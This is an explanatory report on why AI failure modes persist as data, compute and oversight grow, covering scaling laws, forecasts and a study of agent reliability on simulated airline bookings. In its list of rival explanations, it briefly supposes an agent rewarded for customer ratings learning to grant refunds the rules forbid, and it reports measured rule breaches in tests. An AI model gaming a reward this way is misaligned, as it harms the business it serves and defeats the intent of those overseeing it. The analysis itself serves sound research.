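# Why AI systems keep failing in the same ways as data, compute and oversight grow: diminishing returns and the rival explanations

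## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Developers improve AI systems mainly by training them on more data with more computing power and by having more people check their work. Systems fail less often as these resources grow, but some kinds of mistake keep appearing in model after model, and researchers disagree about why this happens and how long it will last.

Take an invented airline whose customer-service agent receives 1,000 requests a day. An agent here is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) with the means to act as well as talk: it can look up a booking, move a passenger to another flight or pay a refund. It deals properly with 900 of the requests and fails on 100. Some of those customers get the wrong amount of money back. Others get an answer from a baggage policy that the airline dropped last year, and every so often the agent stops halfway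 through a rebooking. What would remove the 100 failures? The airline could wait for a larger model, pay for more examples of good service, or hire staff to review the answers. One common argument holds that all of this will help by less and less, and that some of the failures will outlast it:

1. As developers add data, computing power or oversight, errors fall, but each further cut costs more than the one before.
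2. The remaining errors cluster in a few recognisable types.
3. Data, computing power and oversight are all limited.
4. So those types of error will persist.

Oversight means that people, or AI systems acting for them, judge and correct what a system does. A failure mode is a recognisable type of error, such as charging a customer the wrong amount. It is persistent if it recurs across model generations or after attempts to fix it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested models from three companies on simulated airline requests, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common failure mode across all of them.

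### Slowing, stopping and harder work

It is tempting to go straight from "errors fall ever more slowly" to "some errors will never go away". That doesn't follow, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose every tenfold increase in training data halves the agent's failures. If *r* is the amount of data as a multiple of what the airline started with, then

failures per 1,000 = 100 × *r*^(−0.3), approximately.

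More data brings steeply diminishing returns. Cutting the airline's failures from 100 to 10 takes roughly 2,000 times as much data, and cutting them from 10 to 1 takes roughly 2,000 times as much again. Engineers count such tenfold cuts in nines (90% success is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three), so each extra nine requires the same 2,000-fold increase. Under the formula, though, enough data can reduce failures to any level above zero.

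An error floor, by contrast, is a failure rate that more of a given resource cannot lower. If no amount of data can prevent failures on 5 of the 1,000 requests, the formula becomes 5 + 95 × *r*^(−0.3), and the airline cannot get below 5 failures by buying data. It might still do so another way, since a floor for one resource isn't necessarily a floor for all of them.

Failures can also persist without any floor. The airline, pleased with its agent, starts sending it work that staff used to handle, such as group bookings and disputed charges. The failure rate stays the same because the requests get harder as the agent improves.

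| Training data, as a multiple of the start | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures if progress slows, with no floor | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Failures if progress slows towards a floor of 5 | 100 | 53 | 29 | 17 | 11 | 8 |
| Failures with no floor but ever harder requests | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On one day's 1,000 requests, chance would hide the difference between 25 failures and 29, so the airline could run for a long time without knowing whether its failure rate had a floor. It would be easier, at least in principle, to detect whether requests had become harder, because the airline could give the new model the old requests and count the failures again. Rabanser and colleagues point out that researchers also keep designing harder benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to match what models can do, so the best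 models may keep looking far from perfect however much they improve.

Slowing improvement leads to persistent failures only if resources are limited, as the argument assumes, and the limit is reached before the failures become too rare for anyone to mind. The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the numbered steps, that nobody finds a fix that takes fewer resources. The clustering of errors may weaken the argument here, because a cluster of similar mistakes can be much easier to fix than a hundred unrelated ones. If a large share of the failures are wrong refunds, the airline can have an ordinary calculating program work out every refund and remove most of that cluster without any new training data.

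### What training improves

Much of the evidence that errors fall ever more slowly concerns pre-training loss, which customers never see. Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts the numbers inside a model over a vast run of examples to lower a score called the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The result is a base model. Post-training, which does not affect pre-training loss, then shapes how the model behaves, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes post-training as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants.

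A model can get much better without its loss falling. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pre-training losses were about equal, but on a general measure of capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss could presumably also fall for years without a model getting any better at calculating refunds, because loss is an average over a great deal of text and refund calculations are a tiny part of it.

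Pre-training loss has recently fallen faster, which the argument would not lead anyone to expect but does not rule out. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, described the growth of pre-training as having stalled, with reinforcement learning taking over as the main trend from late 2024. OpenAI then published loss figures for 13 of its models, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Those figures show loss over time, whereas the argument is about loss relative to resources. If a company spends faster or finds better methods, its loss can fall faster over time even while each extra unit of computing reduces it by less than the last. Ord had drawn this distinction earlier, in Forethought's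 *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), where he noted that progress over time can be impressive even when progress per unit of resource is not.

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, as distinct from how hard a task it can sometimes do. Imagine an airline has two AI agents that each succeed on 90% of customer requests. One always fails on refunds to gift cards and hardly ever on anything else, so the airline can send those refunds to a human and leave the rest to the agent. The other fails on a different 10% of requests every day, so the airline can't plan for its failures. A benchmark that reports only the success rate gives both agents the same score.

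### Rival explanations

"Diminishing returns" describes the shape of a curve but doesn't explain why the remaining failures are so hard to remove. There are several possible explanations, and any number of them could apply to the same agent.

- Unfamiliar inputs. A passenger asks about something that the training data hardly covered, like travelling with a beehive. Each such request is rare, but there are so many kinds of them (the "long tail") that together they are common.
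- Noise and missing information. Some of the past cases the agent learned from contain wrong refunds, and some customers leave out the one fact on which the right answer depends. A bigger model cannot recover a fact that nobody supplied.
- Badly specified goals. The airline rewards the agent for high customer ratings because ratings are easy to measure, and the agent learns to hand out refunds that the rules don't allow.
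- Limits of oversight. Reviewers read only a sample of the conversations, and they may not notice when a complicated fare calculation is wrong.
- The structure of long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail on almost one in five rebookings of 20 steps, if the mistakes are independent and it never catches one.

These causes need different remedies. More data should help with beehives, though slowly, but it would do nothing about a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The airline would have to run tests to find out how its 100 failures divide among the causes.

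### Who argues what

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, is the best-known critic of scaling. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argues that pure scaling, meaning more data and more chips, has failed to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. The scaling laws behind the strategy are fitted formulas for how loss falls as a model's size, data or computing power grows. Marcus has two objections to them, both dating from his March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall". The first is that the formulas describe how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding. The second is that they are observed regularities that might stop holding, much as the long trend of improvement in computer chips arguably slowed.

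Marcus adds that the same faults keep returning. Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, had 15 times the computing power of its predecessor, yet it still gave Marcus an account of a sizeable earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened. He says nearly all the companies follow the same recipe and get mild improvements, but haven't cured the "unreliability, hallucinations, and occasionally absurd reasoning" of the earliest language models. (A hallucination is a confident statement of something false.) He concedes that scaling may be part of the solution.

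The weak point is the evidence that the failures recur. A single example, such as an invented earthquake, shows that a failure mode still exists but not how often it happens. If the failure rate fell from one answer in ten to one in a thousand, a determined critic could still find plenty of examples. Still, the claim that these errors would persist through a fifteenfold increase in computing power was a real prediction, and it came true.

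As a remedy, Marcus proposes combining neural networks, the technology behind language models, with explicit rules and logic. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call this the most promising path to robust reasoning. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he says AI companies have already begun doing this without advertising it, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

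The results AI systems produced in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that progress has stalled. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, discusses the proof alongside OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the 706 significant results that OpenAI released together a month later. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and then explains why this success may not extend to many other fields. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and the proof relied on two things that have no equivalent in medicine or business: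 Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, draws a far more alarming conclusion. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as expecting the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test". The two men agree that the outcome depends on whether there is a verifier, a procedure for checking whether an output is correct, but they disagree about how much of the world can be checked this way. In the airline example, a program can check the agent's refunds against the fare rules, but it can't check whether the agent understood what an upset passenger was asking for.

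Strictly speaking, none of this refutes Marcus's claim about *pure* scaling, because the systems of 2026 also rely on reinforcement learning and on tools such as Lean. But if no leading system is a product of pure scaling, we can learn little from the failure of pure scaling about the errors those systems will keep making. Marcus's recent complaints are mostly about trustworthiness. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) grants that there is an argument that things are improving, but maintains that the systems still follow instructions poorly.

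Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton make the narrower claim that developers have to pursue reliability separately from capability. They found that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which models rapidly became more capable. They accept that a model capable enough never to make a mistake would also be reliable, but answer that current models are nowhere near that. They also note that how much reliability matters depends on the job. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone. Their argument doesn't imply that the failures are permanent. If anything, it suggests that developers have focused on capability when they also needed to work on reliability.

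Ord's argument is about cost. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, by Tremlett and Ord (2026), he describes steady gains that come from exponentially growing inputs, and concludes that such gains are bound to be temporary. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws will continue to hold, since companies could run short of money or text even if they do, and he accepts that new methods may take over as gains from the old ones shrink. His argument therefore supports a slowdown but not a floor. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he still expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with a leading model, and suspected that answers were getting vaguer, and so harder to catch out, rather than more accurate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects to the economic part of his argument because the cost of reaching any given level of capability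 falls fast. Both could be right, since each new improvement can cost far more than the last even as earlier improvements keep getting cheaper.

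## How errors fall as data and compute grow

Ord's argument about cost rests on scaling laws. The most common one has the same form as the airline's formula with a floor of 5 failures:

L = E + A / C^a

*L* is the loss and *C* is compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training, which was about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The fraction A / C^a is the avoidable part of the loss. *A* sets its initial size, and the exponent *a* sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute halves this part if *a* is 0.3, but leaves 89% of it if *a* is 0.05. *E* is a constant, the loss that would remain however much compute was used, because even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose next.

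Compute lowers the loss by paying for a larger model and for more text to train it on. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out how the formula follows from a longer one in which each of these has its own term:

L = E + P / N^α + Q / D^β

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and *P* and *Q* are constants like *A*. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. If the developer splits the budget optimally, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the exponent for compute is a = αβ / (α + β). This is always smaller than either α or β, because each increase in compute has to be split between more parameters and more tokens.

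### The early fits

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, made these formulas famous. Its fits had no constant, and the exponent for compute was 0.05. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a constant, *E*, which they estimated at 1.69 from several hundred training runs. Their exponents were 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. They used the results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Their formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94. If the fit was right, 87% of that loss would remain no matter how much compute was added.

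In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of DeepMind's charts, refitted the same formula and got a constant of 1.82. This lowers the estimate of the avoidable part of Chinchilla's loss from 0.25 to 0.16. The estimate changed because they fitted the curve differently, without any new models being trained.

Each number applies to one collection of text, cut into tokens in one way, so neither is a limit on AI in general. OpenAI's newest models have losses below 0.8, but these are measured on OpenAI's own code, and code is presumably easier to predict than general text. Developers have moved away from DeepMind's recipe, which gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), companies now train leading models up to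 100 times past the point the recipe recommends, because smaller models with more training are cheaper to use.

### A million times the compute

Ord's best-known calculation, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, starts from the exponent of 0.05. To halve a loss proportional to 1 / C^0.05, where C is compute, a developer has to double C^0.05. Since 0.05 is one twentieth, this takes 20 doublings of compute, an increase of about a millionfold (2^20). OpenAI's 2020 chart shows the loss falling from 6 to 3 over about that increase in compute. The slowness of the decline is easy to miss because both axes are logarithmic and the software scaled each to fit the data, so any power law would run from one corner to the other.

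A million-fold increase in compute is less daunting than it sounds if compute grows fast enough. Ord cites estimates that the compute in leading training runs was growing fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these multiply effective compute by twelve each year, which at an exponent of 0.05 lowers the loss by about 12% a year and halves it in five and a half years. Keeping up that pace requires training compute to continue quadrupling every year. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord allowed for another million-fold increase but said of the halving after that, "probably it's game over".

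Including the constant *E* in the formula changes this calculation more than one might expect. DeepMind's two exponents combine into an exponent for compute of about 0.15, so halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 90 times the compute, or about 50 times with the re-estimated exponents. Halving the whole loss becomes impossible, because half of 1.94 is well below the constant, 1.69. Ord noticed that the best results on DeepMind's chart follow a line that bends, and took the bend as evidence of scaling even worse than a power law, but a constant would also produce such a bend. Much the same data can therefore be read as very slow progress with no end or as faster progress towards a limit, depending on whether the formula includes *E*.

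People also mean different things by "diminishing returns". Every power law has them in the ordinary sense. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on essayist Gwern Branwen's website, uses the phrase only for results worse than the known power laws predict. By that definition, Ord's million-fold calculation describes normal scaling.

### Why loss is not a failure rate

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers compute loss. They give the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69 and a probability of 25% gives 1.39. The loss is the average of these numbers over a long text, and computing it doesn't involve testing the model on any task.

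*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's losses and argued that companies should use loss as a common measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. As probabilities, these figures mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40%, and the mathematical model 47%. Hardly anyone would guess from 40% and 47% that GPT-4 struggled with school mathematics competitions while the mathematical model could do original research.

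A small fall in average loss can hide a large gain in accuracy. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the airline's text is a refund amount, and a new model assigns the correct amount a probability of 99% where the old one assigned it 10%. If the models choose tokens according to these probabilities, the error rate on refund amounts falls from 90% to 1%. The average loss falls by only about 0.0002, too little to see on a typical chart.

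Post-training further loosens the link between pre-training loss and capability, as with GPT-4o and o3. In Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). Part of the difference is that o3 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and pre-training loss does not measure what a model can do with that reasoning.

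Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's losses, which had been falling by about 0.022 a year, have fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. If loss tracked capability closely, capability should have sped up at the same time, but it didn't, at least on two indexes that combine many benchmarks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem, so capability can rise while loss hardly moves, or loss can fall while capability hardly moves.

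Forecasts of actual failure rates have not held up well either. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported a projection of how often programs written by AI would work. In it, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share that worked from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would bring it to about 80%, and a trillion dollars only to 90%. By the time CSET published, the record was already above those numbers because people had found better ways to use existing models. The projection may well have been right about the effect of bigger budgets alone.

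### Two curves that start out alike

Suppose instead that the airline could plot its agent's failure rate directly against data and compute, and that the rate started at 20%. Let *x* be the amount of data and compute as a multiple of the starting amount. The table compares three formulas for the failure rate. Only the second has a floor, which is 1%.

| Resources, *x* | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
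|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / √x | 20% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 + 0.19 / √x | 20% | 7.0% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 / x^0.455 | 20% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

At ten times the starting resources, the first two formulas predict 63 and 70 failures in a test of 1,000 requests, a difference that is again too small to distinguish from chance. At 10,000 times the resources, they predict 2 and 12 failures, and a test of the same size would show which one is more accurate.

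A bigger test at *x* = 10 would not show the airline whether its error rate has a floor. The third formula, which has no floor but a slightly smaller exponent, gives the same 7.0% as the formula with a floor. To tell the two apart, the airline would have to know the exponent already or spend much more. Roughly the same thing happened with Chinchilla's constant, when two teams fitted one formula to nearly the same data and got noticeably different limits. A critic therefore cannot conclude from early flattening that the error rate will stop falling at 1%, nor can a company rule that out because its results form a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

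### Moving the curve

Developers keep moving the curve, which this section has so far treated as fixed. They find better training methods, clean up their data, add reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. Whether this answers Ord depends on whether it changes the curve's position or its slope. If a new method makes all training three times as efficient, reaching any given loss takes a third of the compute, but the exponent stays the same and the next halving still takes a million-fold increase. A method that raised the exponent would make the curve steeper, and each further step would then take much less compute than people now expect.

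Ord thinks efficiency gains have only moved AI systems along the same curve. Lu largely agrees about the mechanism but is more optimistic about the result, because better chips and methods make it cheaper to move along that curve. In Lu's view, the avoidable loss can keep falling every year on a steady budget, but only as long as efficiency keeps doubling.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and many took far less. That is under five times the compute used for GPT-4, yet the models are much more capable. Bigger training runs were therefore not the main cause of the improvement.

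Patel and Han tried to measure where such gains come from. They took a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The two effects hardly interacted, so together they cut the compute needed roughly 44-fold over six years. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that much research on model design has gone into making huge training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't measure. They also say the gains could run out, because developers can only filter the internet so many times. The study did not examine whether text written by AI can make up the shortfall.

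Slopes may change too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help more as training runs get larger. One is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. In the paper's hypothetical example, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the improvement grew smoothly in between, an exponent of 0.05 would become about 0.056, and halving the loss would take about 260,000 times the compute instead of a million times.

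OpenAI's drop in loss in 2026 should be the best evidence available, but it is hard to use because, as Raschka complains, the chart's horizontal axis shows dates rather than compute. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. If so, loss fell a lot at once, but the rate at which it falls as compute grows did not change. Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts this but concedes it's possible, given how little text OpenAI used for the measurement.

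### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning did change the slope of capability against time. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's scores rose in a roughly straight line both before and after the change, which looks more like a one-time increase in speed at each company than like steady acceleration.

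The speed-up may have been temporary. A comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning was only catching up with pre-training in its use of compute, and that this will bring progress forward by less than a year in total. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on most of its measures but none on a set of unusual programming tasks where models get five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI guesses that companies hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these. Faster progress in mathematics and coding may therefore not extend to the airline's baggage complaints.

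Ord expects these newer gains to run out, and much of the rest of his series, as Tremlett and Ord summarise it, explains why. In pre-training, a model gets a correction on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which Ord estimates cuts the information it can take in per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and a million. He finds that reinforcement learning scales much worse than either pre-training or longer reasoning. Longer reasoning, however, adds to the company's costs every time the model answers. OpenAI's charts for the release of o1 showed accuracy on a mathematics test rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much compute as the last.

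Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that the recent gains depend on increasingly expensive answers. A commenter there proposes checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it doesn't, longer tasks don't cost more per hour of work, and Ord's worry about affordability is much weaker.

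### What forecasters conclude

In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He expected the larger slowdown to come later because reinforcement learning could grow perhaps tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. More computing power was also on its way, and companies could keep up their benchmark scores by using more compute on each answer. Given OpenAI's falling losses and the results in mathematics since then, even the small slowdown is hard to see. It is too early to judge his prediction for 2027 and beyond.

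Other forecasts of a slowdown are based on the supply of resources. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around the time natural text runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to finish, and that investors unsure of their returns will want to see results from one project before funding the next.

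The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has shortened his forecast. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" off. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 they were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is best at, because much of it consists of trying ideas and checking them against a number, such as loss on unseen text. If AI takes over that work, it will find the next efficiency gains itself. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that progress there on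 well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

nostalgebraist doubts that last step and thinks the speed-up at Anthropic may just be the change that OpenAI went through in 2024, arriving late. Tom Davidson, who studies the possible effects of automated AI research at Forethought, accepts that AI has sped up the work. But as Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes, a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow things down later on, and some methods may only reveal their worth in larger training runs than anyone can yet afford.

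Ege Erdil, who worked on the re-estimate of Chinchilla's constant and is now at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil says he disagrees with faster forecasts over one idea, that AI could improve AI many times over on a fixed stock of computing power, with efficiency gains alone replacing everything extra compute would have provided. He puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil still expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by the end of 2027.

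Patel's optimism is less about everyday reliability than his dates suggest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace his video editor.

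## What measurements show about reliability

A system this uneven needs more than one score to describe it. Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a failure can kill people. Engineers in those fields ask whether a machine behaves the same way every time (consistency), whether it copes with poor conditions (robustness), whether anyone can tell when it is about to fail (predictability) and how much damage its failures do (safety). The team turned these questions into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

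The models were tested on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require some mix of web searches, file reading and calculation, and people typically get more than 90% of such questions right. In τ-bench, which resembles the invented airline, the agent talks to a simulated passenger and makes changes in a booking system. It succeeds only if the system ends up exactly as it should. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks and left out the 24 that had faulty answer keys or ambiguous instructions.

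Each agent tried each task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the requests with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences, injected timeouts and server errors into a fifth of the agent's tool calls, and changed the names and formats of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded on a scale from 0 to 100. An older model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for broken rules.

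The overall reliability score, an average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, rose slightly over the two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### The same request five times

If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

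(2*p* − 1)²

Suppose the airline's agent gets a particular rebooking right four times out of five, so *p* is 0.8. The formula divides the variance of the results, *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16, by its maximum, which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, and subtracts the ratio from 1. The score is therefore 0.36. Five out of five would score 1, and three out of five 0.04. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. An early version of the study mistakenly gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, four readers spotted the mistake independently.

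An agent that fails five times out of five also scores 1. The team designed the metric this way to measure reliability apart from capability, but it makes the scores easy to misread. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the four most accurate agents score 0.83 or 0.84 for outcome consistency, and the two least accurate score 0.82 and 0.84. The nine in between score from 0.58 to 0.76. A model that improves from very low to middling accuracy may therefore look less consistent, because it has started to get some things right some of the time.

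The airline scores for three models come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They are consistent with three runs per task rather than the five in the paper (79.5% accuracy, for example, is 62 successes in 78 runs). With three runs, a task with mixed results always scores 0.11 and any other task scores 1. Because there are few tasks, the number of each kind can be calculated from the scores.

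| 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every run | 1–3 | 12–13 | 18–19 |
| Wrong on every run | 16–18 | 7–8 | 2–3 |
| Mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The consistency score barely changes, even though GPT-5.5 handles around 18 kinds of request correctly every time and Claude 3 Haiku handled at most three. An airline would call that a large gain in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues could fairly reply by pointing to the third row, where the number of requests whose result is a matter of luck falls from seven to five, too small a difference to count as a change in a test of this size.

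The GAIA results support them more strongly. GPT-5.5 answered 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was 0.60, compared with 0.58. Other agents with roughly similar accuracy were much more consistent, so mid-range accuracy doesn't fully explain the low score. GPT-5.5 also varied in how much time and money it used. Its score for steadiness in this was 0.61, which corresponds to a typical variation of about half the average. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents in general choose much the same kinds of action from one run to the next but take them in a different order, and that the amount of computing they use is hard to predict.

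Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their behavior varies more. That may be right, but smaller models also fail more often, and a model that fails the same task every time is counted as consistent.

### Knowing when it is wrong

The predictability measures use the agents' confidence ratings. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Calibration improved a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33 on the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89. Early models reported high confidence on almost every task, while newer models report average confidence much closer to their average success rate.

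An average doesn't much help an airline choose which 50 of today's conversations a person should check. The airline needs the agent to be less confident on the tasks it fails than on those it gets right, which the team calls discrimination. They measure it by taking every pair of one success and one failure and calculating the share in which the success had the higher confidence rating. An agent that assigns ratings at random scores about 0.5. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every request and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the airline choose which conversations to check.

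Discrimination has not improved on GAIA, where the oldest model scored 0.73 and the three most accurate agents scored 0.57, 0.63 and 0.72. It has generally risen on the airline tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 and Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41. Even there, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 rated their work well enough to make setting aside low-confidence cases worthwhile, and they were only modestly good at rating it. Progress may partly explain the stagnation on GAIA, because once an agent stops failing in obvious ways, the failures that remain are the ones it is worst at noticing. The study wasn't designed to test this, but it would be a problem for any plan that relies on the agent to decide when to call for help.

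In robustness tests, most agents coped almost perfectly with timeouts and server errors, but many did noticeably worse when the same question was reworded. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy after rewording. Rewording did less harm on τ-bench, probably because an agent can take only a limited number of actions on a booking. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search, and every later step then builds on the wrong results.

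### Fewer broken rules, but still the wrong refunds

The clearest improvement is in rule-following. The airline tasks have rules about checking who the customer is, making only authorised changes, charging the right amounts and not giving in to pressure. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of its 78 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 5. GPT-5.2 had already reduced the number to 4, so nearly all of the improvement came before 2026. GPT-5.5's breaches were almost as serious as Claude 3 Haiku's, averaging 0.60 against 0.70 on a scale where a medium breach counts 0.5 and a high one counts 1. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay arguing that AI will stay unreliable for a long time, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 committed medium or serious violations on 12% of tasks.

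Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation throughout, which makes them a persistent failure mode. But a violation can remain the most common even as the total number of violations falls by 90%. If GPT-5.5 broke rules in only 5 of 78 runs, it made wrong charges or refunds in at most 5 of them.

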